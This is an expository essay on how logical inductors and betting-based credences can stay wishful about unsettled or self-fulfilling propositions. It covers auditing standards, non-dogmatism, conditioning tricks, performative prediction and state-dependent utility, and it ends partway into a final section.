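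Dwork and colleagues distinguish four levels of access. At the first level, the board sees only files and outcomes. At the second, it also sees the program's prediction for each patient, and passing is then roughly equivalent to multicalibration, or calibration within each of many groups as well as overall. At the third, the board can also ask for predictions about any other patient, and at the fourth it can read the program's code. Traders in logical induction can read prices, including prices for sentences other than the day's. A trader's program might contain a copy of the agent's code, but the trader may not have time to run it.

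An auditor with enough time to run the code could catch the agent that blurs its answers. To set its prices, the agent works out whether each sentence is true and then discards part of the result. The auditor can read the full result before the agent discards any of it. Real outcomes always match this result, while simulated outcomes match it only half of the time for sentences priced at 0.5, and so 70 percent of the time overall. But if the agent in the prize example never does the second computation when it sets its prices, its code contains no such result.

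The standard is much harder to meet when auditors have more access. If the auditors are circuits of size s and see only individual predictions, a predictor of size proportional to s/ε² can always pass. If they can also ask for other predictions, the predictor may need to be vastly larger than they are, assuming that certain counting problems are as hard as they seem. Dwork and colleagues therefore argue that auditors of risk scores, such as those courts use, should at least be able to query the algorithm.

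More recent work shows that a predictor can sometimes withstand auditors larger than itself. A 2009 theorem of Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan guarantees an efficient imitation of any random yes-or-no process, but guarantees only that it fools auditors smaller than itself. Dwork and Tankala's *Supersimulators* (2025) proves that there are also efficient imitations that fool polynomially larger auditors, by letting the limit on the auditors' size depend on the process, below a fixed ceiling. *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025) traces the idea to the earlier construction for auditors who can read the predictor's code, since such auditors must be larger than that code.

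These auditors are less strict than traders in one respect. A bias that makes a difference smaller than ε passes the audit, but a trader that can identify even a tiny bias will make unlimited profits from it if the bias never fades and the answers keep coming in. *Defensive Generation* (2026) comes closer to the traders' standard with an efficient method for predicting outcomes as they arrive. The method's total error after T predictions grows in proportion to √T, the best possible rate, so its average error tends to 0.

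*Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) turns the standard into a statistical test for existing classifiers. The tester trains a distinguisher on held-out data, then checks whether it can tell real outcomes from simulated ones. A classifier that passes may still have a bias that this distinguisher did not learn to detect.

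## Can a logical inductor stay wishful about sentences that are never settled?

The deductive process eventually settled every question in these examples, however hard, and by then the traders had caught up. But if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the process leaves infinitely many sentences unsettled, so it never confirms or refutes a hope about one of them.

A program could go through every proof in Peano arithmetic, from the shortest up, and stop if it finds a contradiction. Almost no mathematicians expect it to stop. But Kurt Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove that the search runs forever, unless it is inconsistent. It also cannot prove that the search stops, unless it proves something false. Suppose a logical inductor will win a prize if the search ever stops. It can settle permanently on a credence of 0.99 that the search will stop.

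### Tickets that never pay out

A ticket on "the search stops" never pays its dollar, but no proof ever shows that it is worthless. If traders had to collect their winnings to exploit an agent, the agent could price this ticket however it liked, even changing the price every day. The definition of exploitation prevents this by valuing tickets in plausible worlds. On every day, the search stops in some of those worlds and runs forever in others.

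Suppose the agent's price stays at 0.99, and a sceptical trader sells it 1,000 tickets. The trader gains $990 in the worlds where the search runs forever and loses $10 in the worlds where it stops. No proof will ever rule out the worlds where it stops, so the trader can never free the $10 for another bet. If it can afford to lose at most $10, it has to stop selling, and it can never gain more than $990. At any fixed price between 0 and 1, the possible gain from these tickets is a fixed multiple of the possible loss, so limiting the loss also limits the gain.

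The trader that sold tickets on heads at 70 cents grew rich because the process announced each toss the next day. Suppose somebody tosses the coin in a sealed room and never announces the results. The world in which every toss lands heads stays plausible, and in that world the trader loses 30 cents a ticket. If it deals only in single tosses and can lose at most a dollar, it can sell only 3⅓ tickets in total, so it can never gain more than $2.33.

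The theorems about frequencies, calibration and bias all assume that the sentences get settled, so they don't apply to these tickets. A trader can still profit from an unsettled sentence if its price moves up and down forever, or if the price gets too close to 0 or 1.

### How much doubt the criterion demands

Non-dogmatism is the theorem that keeps the limiting price of every unsettled sentence strictly between 0 and 1.

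Garrabrant and colleagues sketch a trader that keeps the price of a never-settled sentence from tending to 0. It starts with a dollar and spends 50 cents on one ticket when the price falls below 1/2, 25 cents on a second when it falls below 1/4, 12.5 cents on a third below 1/8, and so on. It never spends more than its dollar, but if the price tends to 0, it keeps buying tickets forever. After 20 purchases, it is at least $19 up in the worlds where the sentence is true. Those worlds always remain plausible, so the trader exploits the market. A trader that does the same with the sentence's negation keeps the price from tending to 1.

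The theorem restricts only the limit, so an agent may still be certain of an unsettled hope for any finite number of days.

The Occam bounds relate the required doubt to the complexity of the sentence. Let κ(s) be the length in binary digits of the shortest program that prints the sentence s, in a format where no program is the beginning of another. For every logical inductor there is a constant C, greater than 0, such that every unsettled sentence s satisfies

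C × 2^(−κ(s)) ≤ P∞(s) ≤ 1 − C × 2^(−κ(s)).

The proof uses a series of traders. The kth trader buys up to k + 1 tickets on each sentence s whose price falls below 2^(−κ(s))/(k + 1), so it spends at most 2^(−κ(s)) on any one sentence. The format of the programs ensures that these amounts add up to at most a dollar over all sentences. If the lower bound failed for every C, then for every k the kth trader would at some point hold k + 1 tickets on a sentence that the process never refutes. It would then be at least k dollars ahead in some plausible world, and Garrabrant and colleagues show that no logical inductor allows this for every k.

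The bounds do restrict an agent with infinitely many hopes. The nth sentence on a computable list has a program only slightly longer than n written in binary, so 2^(−κ) shrinks only slightly faster than 1/n. The agent's credence in the nth sentence therefore cannot settle at 1 − 1/n² for every n.

However, the bounds barely restrict the limiting price of a single hoped-for sentence. If the shortest program for the sentence has 20 binary digits and C is 1/1,000, the limiting price may lie anywhere from about one in a billion to about one in a billion below 1. The criterion does not fix C in advance, so a more wishful inductor may have a smaller C.

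A third theorem, uniform non-dogmatism, covers infinite lists of sentences. If a program can list the sentences, and they are jointly consistent with the axioms, then their limiting prices all stay above a single positive number ε. Garrabrant and colleagues apply this to the sentences "the first n axioms of set theory all hold", and show that an inductor's credence in all of the infinitely many axioms together must stay positive. That credence would be 0 if the inductor gave each axiom even odds, independently of the others.

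The theorem rules out the prices for the sealed coin that most people would call neutral. If the limiting prices were those of fair, independent tosses, "the first n tosses all landed heads" would have a limiting price of 1/2ⁿ, which falls below any positive ε as n grows. So a logical inductor must keep some fixed positive credence that every toss landed heads, and some that every toss landed tails. The theorem doesn't determine how large either credence should be, so an agent that hopes for heads can make the first large as long as the second stays above zero.

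### Making an inductor more hopeful

These theorems limit how hopeful an inductor may be, but do not show that very hopeful inductors exist. One way to build them uses conditional prices. The price of φ given ψ on a particular day is

Pₙ(φ given ψ) = Pₙ(φ and ψ) / Pₙ(ψ),

capped at 1. The cap matters only early on, when the market may not have learned how "and" works. If it prices "φ and ψ" at 0.12 and ψ at 0.01, for example, the ratio would be 12.

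Suppose a logical inductor replaces all its prices with its prices conditional on ψ. The result is a logical inductor for the original axioms together with ψ, by a theorem called closure under conditioning. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this by copying trades from one market to the other. Suppose the original market prices "φ and ψ" at 10 cents and ψ at 40 cents, so the conditional price of φ is 25 cents. Whenever a trader buys a ticket on φ in the conditional market, a copycat in the original market buys one ticket on "φ and ψ" and sells a quarter of a ticket on ψ. This costs the copycat nothing, because the purchase and the sale are each worth 10 cents. If ψ is false, both tickets are worthless. If ψ is true, the copycat gains 75 cents when φ is true and loses 25 cents when φ is false, just like the trader it copies. So, apart from some technical details, a trader that exploited the conditional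 market could be turned into one that exploited the original.

If the agent conditions on the hope itself, "the search stops", its price for that sentence goes to 1, and it becomes a logical inductor for a process that lists the sentence as proved. The original process never proves the sentence, so relative to that process the agent is dogmatic and some trader exploits it.

But the agent can condition on something slightly weaker. Let s be the sentence "the search stops", and suppose an inductor's limiting price for it is q = 0.1. The inductor also prices sentences about the sealed coin. Each toss is formally a new yes-or-no symbol that does not appear in the axioms or the deductive process. It combines with other sentences only through words such as "and", "or" and "not".

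There are 2ᵏ possible results for the first k tosses. Their limiting prices add up to 1, so at least one result, r, has a limiting price of at most 1/2ᵏ. Now let the agent condition on the sentence "the search stops, or the first k tosses came out as r". Call this sentence ψ. Its limiting price is at most q + 1/2ᵏ. Since s implies ψ, the price of "s and ψ" has the same limit as the price of s, so

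P∞(s given ψ) = P∞(s) / P∞(ψ) ≥ q / (q + 1/2ᵏ).

With ten tosses, this is 0.1/(0.1 + 1/1,024), or about 0.99. More tosses bring the price as close to 1 as the agent likes, even if the original price was very low:

| Tosses | Minimum new price if q = 0.1 | Minimum new price if q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 0.99999 | 0.999 |

So far this agent is a logical inductor only for a process that lists ψ as proved. To get one for the original process, we delete every price that involves the tosses. Suppose that a trader dealing only in the remaining sentences could exploit the remaining prices by the original standard. We can extend any world that is plausible by that standard, whatever is true in it about arithmetic, to a world where the tosses came out as r and ψ is true. Conversely, any world that is plausible when ψ counts as proved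 is also plausible by the original standard if we ignore the tosses. The trader's holdings therefore have the same possible values under both standards, so the trader would also exploit the conditional market, which contradicts the theorem. The hopeful agent is therefore a logical inductor for the original process.

Conditioning on ψ is almost as good as conditioning on s, because the only other way for ψ to be true is a coincidence with a price of at most 1/1,024. But unlike s, ψ is compatible with every possibility about arithmetic, because the coincidence could always have happened. If the inductor treats the tosses as nearly independent of s and gives r a price of 1/1,024, conditioning on ψ multiplies the odds on s by about 1,024. The wish acts like the radical probabilists' virtual evidence, except that nothing supports it.

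An agent that wanted the search to run forever could condition on "the search runs forever, or the tosses came out as r", and its credence in s would settle near 0. Both agents could start from the same inductor and see the same proofs. Their credences would differ only because their desires did, so the credences are wishful in the dependence sense.

Nearly everybody thinks the search never stops, although no proof in Peano arithmetic will show this. If they are right, the first agent is also wrong. Its credence is not wishful in the drift sense, at least in the long run, because the price converges. But to stay unexploitable, the agent must eventually stop changing what it wants, because a price that followed changing desires forever would not converge.

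The agent does not need to know that its hope is unsettled, which matters because no program can reliably tell settled sentences from unsettled ones. If the agent uses the same method for a hope that the process later refutes, the price of s tends to 0 both before and after conditioning, while the price of r stays positive. The agent therefore ends up sure that the tosses came out as r and gives up the hope, as the criterion requires.

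### Many hopes at once

If the agent has several hopes that are consistent with the axioms and with one another, it can join them with "and" and treat them as one hope. The formula then applies with q as the conjunction's original limiting price. If that price is one in a million, 27 tosses are enough to raise it above 0.99. Each hope then also ends up above 0.99, since it is at least as credible as the conjunction.

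Hopes for mutually exclusive outcomes do not combine in this way. An agent might win one prize if the search stops and another if the search runs forever, but the agent's limiting prices for the two outcomes must add up to 1, so it cannot raise both.

Closure under conditioning also covers some infinite sets. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the agent may add one new condition each day if an efficient program can list the conditions. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … be such a list of hopes, consistent with the axioms and with one another. On day n, the agent conditions on "the first n hopes are all true, or the tosses came out as r". By uniform non-dogmatism, the limiting price of "the first n hopes are all true" is at least some fixed positive number for every n. If there are enough tosses to make r much less likely than that number, every hope on the list has a limiting price above 0.99, and so does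 every conjunction of finitely many of them. By the same argument as before, the prices that don't involve the tosses form a logical inductor for the original process.

For example, suppose somebody tosses a second coin forever in another sealed room, and the agent wants every toss to land heads. Its probability that the first million tosses all landed heads can converge to a value above 0.99, and the same is true for the first billion or any other number.

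### Hopes without a date

If the process never settles a sentence s, it never refutes a consequence of s, because refuting the consequence would also refute s. The same holds for the negation of s. So whether an agent is wishfully confident of s or of its negation, the process will confirm every consequence of that belief that it settles.

Their confidence still cannot extend to related questions that are settled. For any number of steps, Peano arithmetic can prove that the search does not stop within that many steps by following it that far. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a program never stops, then for any computable function f, the price on day n of "the program stops within f(n) steps" tends to 0. This holds however fast f grows, and whether or not the process can prove that the program runs forever.

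The hopeful agent can therefore stay 99 percent confident that the search will stop at some point, while being nearly certain that it will not stop within n steps, 2ⁿ steps, or any larger number that a program can calculate from n. If a prize depended on the search stopping by any of these deadlines, the agent would eventually pay almost nothing for a chance at it.

These credences are coherent, though they sound contradictory, because no finite collection of facts about when the search doesn't stop implies that it never does. In some worlds that satisfy all the axioms, the search stops after a "non-standard" number of steps. Such a number obeys every axiom of Peano arithmetic but is larger than any number one could reach by counting from 0. Since the process never reveals evidence against these worlds, an inductor has to give them some probability, but the criterion doesn't determine how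 much.

The logician Haim Gaifman's work suggests a rule: if an agent eventually sees every instance of a general claim confirmed, its credence in the claim should approach 1 as the confirmations accumulate. An agent that followed this rule would become certain that the search runs forever, whatever it wanted. But Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method of assigning and refining credences can both follow the rule and be coherent in the limit. Logical inductors are computable and coherent in the limit, so they can't follow it, and neither can any other method with those two properties, whether or not it uses bets.

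### Prices that never move

An agent might go further and set all its credences at the start, never changing them. It could choose coherent prices that matched its wishes and gave every theorem a price of 1. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, a post by Diffractor, shows that such fixed prices can never form a logical inductor. The prices would not be computable, but the proof doesn't depend on that.

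In *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, the trader works through a branching list of unsettled sentences, such as those about the sealed coin. The first level has two sentences, for heads and tails. The second has four, for the possible results of two tosses, and the mth has 2ᵐ. Exactly one sentence at each level is true. Each day, the trader sells everything it holds and spends a dollar on the next sentence in the list. Since prices never move, it gets its dollar back each time and never has more than a dollar at risk.

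The prices at each level add up to 1, so some sentence at level m costs at most 1/2ᵐ. When the trader reaches that sentence, its dollar buys at least 2ᵐ tickets. At level 20 that is more than a million tickets, so the trader is more than a million dollars up in the worlds where the sentence is true. Its possible gains grow without limit as it works through the levels, so it exploits the market. These gains can all occur in a single world, because always following the cheaper branch gives one endless sequence of tosses along which the price at least halves at every level.

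Any fixed set of prices is exploitable, whether or not it is wishful. Even a logical inductor's limiting prices would make an agent exploitable if it somehow started with them. So a logical inductor can never finish adjusting its prices for all sentences at once, although each separate price converges. The price of the hope about the search can still settle at 0.99 while other prices keep changing.

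It does seem odd that the beliefs an inductor is approaching would fail the inductor's own test. The post concludes that the criterion is probably too strong, and suggests two ways to weaken the definition of exploitation:

- A trader's gains would count only if they were unlimited across a set of worlds with a positive probability, under some suitable measure. The endless sequence that makes this trader rich has no finite description, and it may be unreasonable to demand protection against a world that nobody could name.
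- A trader's gains would have to tend to infinity in a particular world, instead of merely reaching new highs. In the world where this trader succeeds, it is a dollar down most of the time and only occasionally has a huge fortune.

According to a comment on the post, fixed prices would still be exploitable after the second change. A more careful trader can look for sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … such that the price of "the first n are all true" is at most 1/2ⁿ. It spends 1/2ⁿ dollars on the nth conjunction, so it gets at least one ticket each time and spends no more than a dollar in total. If all the sentences are true together, its wealth grows steadily without limit. This argument is only a sketch and doesn't show how to make the trader continuous.

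The same comment corrects a detail in the post. One version of the post's branching list uses statements that stronger and stronger theories are consistent, but these don't branch freely, because if a stronger theory is consistent, so are the weaker ones. The comment proposes self-referential sentences instead.

Defenders of logical induction also reply that adopting a weaker criterion, one that fixed prices can satisfy, makes little difference to agents that must learn. They are reporting unpublished work from memory, so the claim deserves some caution. It concerns pricing rules, which take whatever a deductive process has proved so far and return a list of prices. They say that a rule that meets the weaker criterion for every possible deductive process also meets the original one. Fixed prices can meet the weaker criterion only for a process they were tailored to in advance. On this view,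 the important feature of logical induction is that one rule works for every process, and the weaker criterion gives such rules no extra freedom.

An agent could still be wishful about the search even if its rule had to work for every process. It could take such a rule and always condition on "the search stops, or the tosses came out as r". The argument for deleting the tosses applies to any process that never mentions them, so the conditioned rule also works for all those processes, although the strength of the agent's wish may vary between them.

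### Two inductors that never agree

The criterion doesn't fix the price of an unsettled sentence, so two logical inductors for the same process can price it differently forever. For example, one may have a limiting price of 0.99 for "the search stops" and the other a limiting price of 0.01. Their prices for any single settled sentence must eventually agree, but neither has to adjust its price for "the search stops" in light of the other's.

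The optimist learns to trust its own later prices because a trader can profit from predictable changes in them. It doesn't learn to trust the pessimist's prices, even though the pessimist is an equally good inductor, because no trader can make the optimist buy or sell at those prices. The optimist could still learn from the pessimist if the pessimist had a better record on similar questions, but neither has a record on unsettled sentences.

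A trader that deals with both inductors can make money as long as they keep trading, like the bettor who dealt with Christensen's married couple. Each ticket it buys from the pessimist for 1 cent and sells to the optimist for 99 cents brings in 98 cents. The pessimist bears the loss in worlds where the search stops, and the optimist bears it in the others. A trader dealing with only one inductor would have to risk ever larger losses to seek unlimited gains, so neither is exploitable by itself.

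## May an agent choose the belief it likes when believing makes it true?

Nobody's beliefs affect whether a search for contradictions in Peano arithmetic ever stops. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, makes the same point about icebergs, which do not respond to a captain's warning. Investors do respond to warnings, so he asks when an influential oracle's predictions would defeat themselves instead of coming true. If a credence can help make itself true, an agent may be able to believe what it likes and be right.

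### Credences that confirm themselves

Fiona wants a bakery to open in her village. It will open if at least two of three investors put money into it. They trust Fiona so much that each of them, independently of the others, invests with a probability equal to her credence that the bakery will open. If her credence is p, all three invest with probability p³ and exactly two invest with probability 3p²(1 − p). The chance that the bakery opens is therefore

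f(p) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³.

A credence p is self-confirming if f(p) = p, meaning that the chance equals the credence once Fiona has it. Here that requires p(2p − 1)(p − 1) = 0, so the self-confirming credences are 0, 1/2 and 1.

| Fiona's credence | Chance that the bakery opens | Average gain from buying a ticket from her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.352 | −4.8 cents |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
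| 0.6 | 0.648 | 4.8 cents |
| 0.9 | 0.972 | 7.2 cents |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

A bettor who knows f can profit on average by buying tickets from Fiona at 60 cents or selling them to her at 40 cents. But if her credence is 1, a ticket costs a dollar and certainly pays a dollar. If it is 0, a ticket costs nothing and pays nothing. If it is 1/2, the bettor might win or lose but breaks even on average. So Fiona can settle on 1, the credence she prefers, and no bettor will profit. A rival baker whom the investors trusted in the same way could settle on 0 just as safely.

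Fiona has to stick to her choice. If she planned to have credence 0 today and 1 tomorrow, she would foresee the change in her credence, and a bettor could exploit it.

The credence of 1/2 is also unstable. Suppose Fiona advises on thousands of such projects a year, and each year she adopts the previous year's success rate as her credence. If she starts at 0.6, her credence rises to about 0.65, 0.72, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.97 over the next five years. If she starts at 0.4, it falls to about 0.35, 0.28, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.03. When the coin landed heads half the time whatever the agent believed, experience worked against an early bias. Here, a little too much hope at the start raises the success rate, which gives her evidence for more hope. A bettor who buys her underpriced tickets is betting on the outcome she wants.

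### When there is a choice

Economists studied this kind of feedback long before anyone proposed logical induction. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) recalls that Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because public predictions can make themselves false. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied in 1954 that a public prediction can influence events and still come true. *Performative Prediction* (2023) explains that this is possible whenever the outcome responds continuously to the prediction.

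Herbert Simon showed this with a simple picture. In a square with the prediction along the bottom and the outcome up the side, the two are equal along one diagonal. An unbroken line that runs from the left edge to the right edge without leaving the square must touch that diagonal, and the prediction is correct where it does.

The argument guarantees at least one self-confirming prediction, but not several to choose from. For two credences to confirm themselves, the chance must rise between them by exactly as much as the credence does. Many self-fulfilling tendencies are too weak for this. If the chance falls as the credence rises, only one credence can confirm itself.

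Elections can produce feedback of this second kind. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives the example of supporters who stay at home because of a forecast that their candidate is almost certain to win. In the paper's model, an extreme forecast pulls the true probability towards 0.5. Suppose the candidate would win with probability 0.8 if nobody published a confident forecast. A forecast of 0.8 would reduce the probability to about 0.69. Only a forecast of about 0.73 would match the probability it produces, whichever candidate the forecaster prefers.

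### The sentence about its own price

The earlier example, a sentence that is true exactly if its price is below 50 cents, is an extreme case. The response jumps from 1 to 0 at 50 cents and never equals the price, so no price is self-confirming.

Garrabrant and colleagues consider an infinite list of sentences, where the nth sentence is true exactly if its price on day n is below 50 cents. They prove that a logical inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n must tend to 50 cents. If the price were above 55 cents on infinitely many days, those days' sentences would all be false, and a patient trader could keep selling tickets on them at a profit. If it were below 45 cents on infinitely many days, those days' sentences would all be true, and the trader could profit by buying.

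An agent that wants these sentences to be true could make them all true by pricing them at 40 cents, but then a trader would buy every one and collect a dollar for each. To avoid that loss, the agent must keep its price so close to 50 cents that traders cannot tell which side it will fall on.

The theorem holds for any other threshold strictly between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a friend with a very precise brain scanner, who asks how confident you are that your credence in this very claim will be below 80 percent at ten tomorrow morning. Becoming sure that the claim is true gives you reason to doubt it, and becoming sure that it is false gives you reason to believe it. Your credence ends up very near 80 percent. With this threshold, the proportion of true sentences on the corresponding list also comes arbitrarily close to 80 percent infinitely often.

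### Which balance the market strikes

The reversed sentence is true exactly if its price is *above* 50 cents. If a market prices every sentence on a list of such sentences at a dollar, they are all true, and if it prices them all at zero, they are all false. No trader can gain from these sentences in either market.

The market maker in Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm looks for prices at which the trading firm can gain almost nothing. Suppose the firm buys more of a ticket the further its price is above 50 cents, and sells more the further it is below. It then has nothing to gain at three prices: 50 cents, where it does not trade, and a dollar and zero, where its trades cannot make a profit. (If the price stayed at exactly 50 cents, the sentences would be false and another trader could profit by selling them, but the two extreme prices are safe.)

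The published algorithm uses the first acceptable set of prices in a list of all possible sets. The order of the list doesn't depend on evidence, and the logical induction criterion gives no reason to prefer one acceptable set over another. The proof requires only that the firm's gains stay within their daily limits. A program could therefore find several acceptable sets each day and adopt the one under which the agent expects things to go best. It would still be a logical inductor, because every step of the proof would still apply.

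The agent can use this freedom to choose its beliefs every day forever on sentences that confirm their own prices. It has no more freedom than before on sentences whose truth does not depend on their prices, because the theorems about bias and frequency hold however it chooses.

Defenders of radical probabilism argue that each day's change in prices cannot always be described as conditioning on the traders' orders. If the orders balance at several sets of prices, they do not determine the new credences. To get the right result, the agent would have to condition on which set it had adopted, so it would need to have chosen its new credences already.

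### The climber's leap

The philosopher William James described a climber in the Alps who can escape only by a dangerous leap. If the climber trusts himself, he will jump firmly and land safely, but if he doubts himself, he will hesitate, jump in despair and fall. James concluded that the climber should believe what he wants to believe, because the belief helps to make itself true.

If full confidence guaranteed success and full doubt guaranteed failure, the climber would be in Fiona's position. His belief would be accurate, yet it seems wishful in the dependence sense, because he would believe the opposite if he wanted to fall. Beforehand, his evidence shows only that he will succeed if he is confident and fail if he is not, which leaves both beliefs open. Once he is confident, he can cite his own confidence as evidence that he will succeed. If his evidence includes his own credences, a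 different desire would have given him different evidence too, so it is unclear whether the dependence definition still applies.

*When wishful thinking works* recommends choosing the self-confirming credence with the best expected consequences. In its example, a patient knows that a pill is a placebo, but the pill will cure him if he believes it will. The post also compares this choice with an ordinary decision. If an agent always acts as it believes it will act, any belief about its next action confirms itself, and choosing the best of these beliefs amounts to choosing the best action. Few people would call it wishful thinking to expect to catch a train because one wants to and has decided to leave early. Fiona's confidence in the bakery resembles a decision in this respect, and the usual norm against letting desires into predictions already has an exception for events a person can influence.

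James's advice is harder to defend if confidence helps but guarantees nothing. Suppose the climber's chance of success is 0.2 + 0.6p. This fits another model in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, in which the chance drifts part of the way towards the forecast:

f(p) = αp + (1 − α)c.

Here c is the chance before any drift and α is the strength of the effect. Unless α is 1, the only self-confirming credence is c. For the climber, α is 0.6 and c is 0.5. (If α were 1, every credence would confirm itself, and philosophers have discussed a version of the leap with exactly this feature.)

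If the climber's credence that he will survive is 0.5, his chance of surviving is also 0.5. If he were certain, his chance would be 0.8. He has good reason to want that certainty, but it would make him wishful in the error sense. Suppose a bettor sold many such climbers, all certain they would survive, a one-dollar ticket that pays a dollar if the buyer survives. The bettor would gain an average of 20 cents per ticket. To be unexploitable, the climber must therefore keep his credence at 0.5, even though this gives him a lower chance of surviving.

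The climber may not be able to choose certainty knowingly in any case. If he expects that being certain would give him a 0.8 chance of making the leap, his credence is really 0.8, which gives him a chance of only 0.68. Taking that into account lowers his chance to about 0.61, and further reflection brings it down towards 0.5. For this reason, *When wishful thinking works* argues that an agent cannot deliberately adopt a belief just for its good consequences if the belief does not confirm itself. The climber would do better if a companion convinced him that the leap was easy.

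### Forecasters with a choice

People who publish forecasts face the same choice on behalf of everyone who trusts them. Because depositors act on what they read, a bank may survive if a respected forecaster says it is sound and fail if the forecaster says it will fail, so either forecast would be accurate.

Rewarding accuracy does not ensure a good choice. Suppose a forecaster's penalty is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Forecasters normally minimize their expected penalty by reporting their true credence. Under this rule, Fiona's expected penalty would be 0.25 at a credence of 1/2 and zero at a credence of 0 or 1. The penalty would give her a reason to make the bakery's fate predictable but no reason to care whether it opened.

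An inaccurate forecast can even have a lower expected penalty than an accurate one. Suppose the climber adopts whatever credence a forecaster announces. If the forecaster announces 0.5, the climber's chance of success is 0.5, so the forecast is accurate, but its expected penalty is 0.25. Announcing certain success gives the climber a chance of 0.8 and reduces the expected penalty to 0.2. Announcing certain failure gives him a chance of 0.2 and has the same expected penalty. A bettor could profit on average from either extreme forecast, so the betting test is stricter than the penalty here.

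A record of accurate forecasts also doesn't show what would have happened if the forecasts had been different. If a forecaster predicts that a hundred shaky banks will fail and they all do, the record is perfect whether or not reassurance would have saved them. To find out, the forecaster would have to announce that a bank was sound before having any reason to believe it. In their discussion of self-fulfilling prophecies in automated prediction, King and Mertens argue that some true predictions are still faulty, even though a history of accuracy seems to count in a predictor's favour.

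*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* asks whether there is an efficient way to find a predictor that influences events and still makes valid predictions. But if either of two forecasts would come true once made, validity gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Some researchers therefore argue that a widely trusted prediction system should tell its users when several forecasts would confirm themselves, and leave the important choices to people. They add that even a system built only to predict will make some of these choices itself, so its designers should treat them as decisions and try to make the system choose well.

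## Can betting behaviour separate a wish from a belief?

In the examples so far, we have inferred an agent's credences from its betting prices, which assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the agent whether or not the proposition is true. But people wish for things that matter to them, and such things often change how much a dollar is worth to them.

### What a dollar is worth

Grace is ill, and her credence that she will recover is 0.5. If she recovers, she will travel, and a dollar will be worth twice as much to her as it would if she stayed ill. Suppose somebody offers her a $1 ticket on her recovery at a price of q dollars. If she recovers, she gains 1 − q dollars at the higher value. If she does not, she loses q dollars at the lower one. She breaks even when

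0.5 × 2 × (1 − q) = 0.5 × 1 × q,

which gives q = 2/3. So Grace will pay 67 cents for a ticket on her recovery and, by the same reasoning, 33 cents for a ticket on staying ill. The two prices add up to 1, so nobody can make a Dutch book against her.

Hugo has the same illness and evidence as Grace. A dollar is worth the same to him whether or not he recovers, but hope has raised his credence in recovery to 2/3. His prices are also 67 and 33 cents, so a bettor cannot tell from them that he is wishful and Grace is not.

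A wish can also be hidden when money is worth more to someone in one outcome than in another. Iris has a credence of 2/3 that she will recover, again because she wants to. But if she recovers, she will return to a well-paid job, so a dollar will be worth half as much to her as it would if she stayed ill. She therefore pays 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if she recovers, and her prices look neutral.

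Economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility, because the usefulness of a dollar depends on the state of the world. If p(s) is the agent's credence in state s and w(s) is the value to it of one more dollar in that state, its price for a small ticket on s is

π(s) = p(s)w(s) / Σ p(t)w(t),

where the sum runs over all the states t. Prices of this form always obey the axioms of probability. In finance they are known as risk-neutral probabilities, since they are the credences that would explain the agent's prices if it cared only about its average winnings. Nau and McCardle (1991) interpret them as products of probabilities and marginal utilities, a marginal utility being the value of one more dollar.

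A homeowner whose credence in a fire is 1 in 1,000 might pay $3 for $1,000 of insurance without being pessimistic, because she would need the money about three times as badly after a fire. *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* makes the same point about any bet that hedges a risk. It draws on the economics blogger Noah Smith, who says that most people judge an asset by itself when they should look at the whole portfolio.

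Making the bets smaller doesn't help. A small bet barely changes how rich Grace is, but a dollar is still worth twice as much to her if she recovers. Nau (1995), in *Coherent decision analysis with inseparable probabilities and utilities*, found that small money gambles reveal only probabilities "distorted by marginal utilities for money", although an observer can still use such gambles to work out which decision is best for the agent. Some followers of de Finetti conclude that he needed only betting rates, and that nobody should expect to find a pure measure of belief behind them. That view may be harmless in statistics, since a statistician usually has no stake in the result, but it is harder to accept here because an agent always has a stake in what it wishes for.

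### Finding the rate of exchange

If an observer knew that a dollar was worth twice as much to Grace when she was well, he could divide her betting odds of 2 to 1 by two and find that she gives even odds on her recovery. The difficulty is inferring that factor of two from her behaviour.

One method works if she can influence the outcome. Suppose exercise slightly raises her chance of recovery, and she exercises until the discomfort outweighs the benefit. A ticket that pays a dollar if she recovers gives her a further reason to exercise, and a ticket that pays a dollar if she stays ill gives her a reason to stop sooner. If a dollar is worth twice as much to her when well, the first ticket adds twice as much to the benefit of exercise as the second takes away. For Hugo the two effects are equal in size.

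In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) writes that the literature generally treats the problem as solvable only when the agent has influence of this kind, a view he rejects. In *Do Bets Reveal Beliefs?*, Baccelli (2017) argues that any complete solution needs preferences that extend beyond choices. For example, Grace may be able to say whether an extra dollar when she is healthy would please her as much as two extra dollars when she is ill, but nobody can offer her a choice between being well and being ill.

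Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, proposes adding a proxy, an event in which the agent has no stake once the original state is fixed. For Grace, this could be the result of a blood test, since she doesn't care about the result itself, only about whether she recovers. A bettor can offer her a bet on a good result that they will cancel unless she recovers. Money then changes hands only if she recovers, so her price is her true credence in a good result given recovery, say 0.8. A second bet, which they cancel unless she stays ill, reveals her credence in a good result given continued illness, say 0.2.

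One way to finish the calculation is to choose a test with a published overall rate of good results that she accepts. If that rate is 50 percent, her credence p in recovery must satisfy 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.5, so p is 0.5. Her own price for a plain bet on a good result can't replace the published rate, because a good result usually goes with recovery, when dollars are worth more to her. She would pay 60 cents for the bet, and the same calculation would wrongly give p as 2/3.

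### The same choices from other credences

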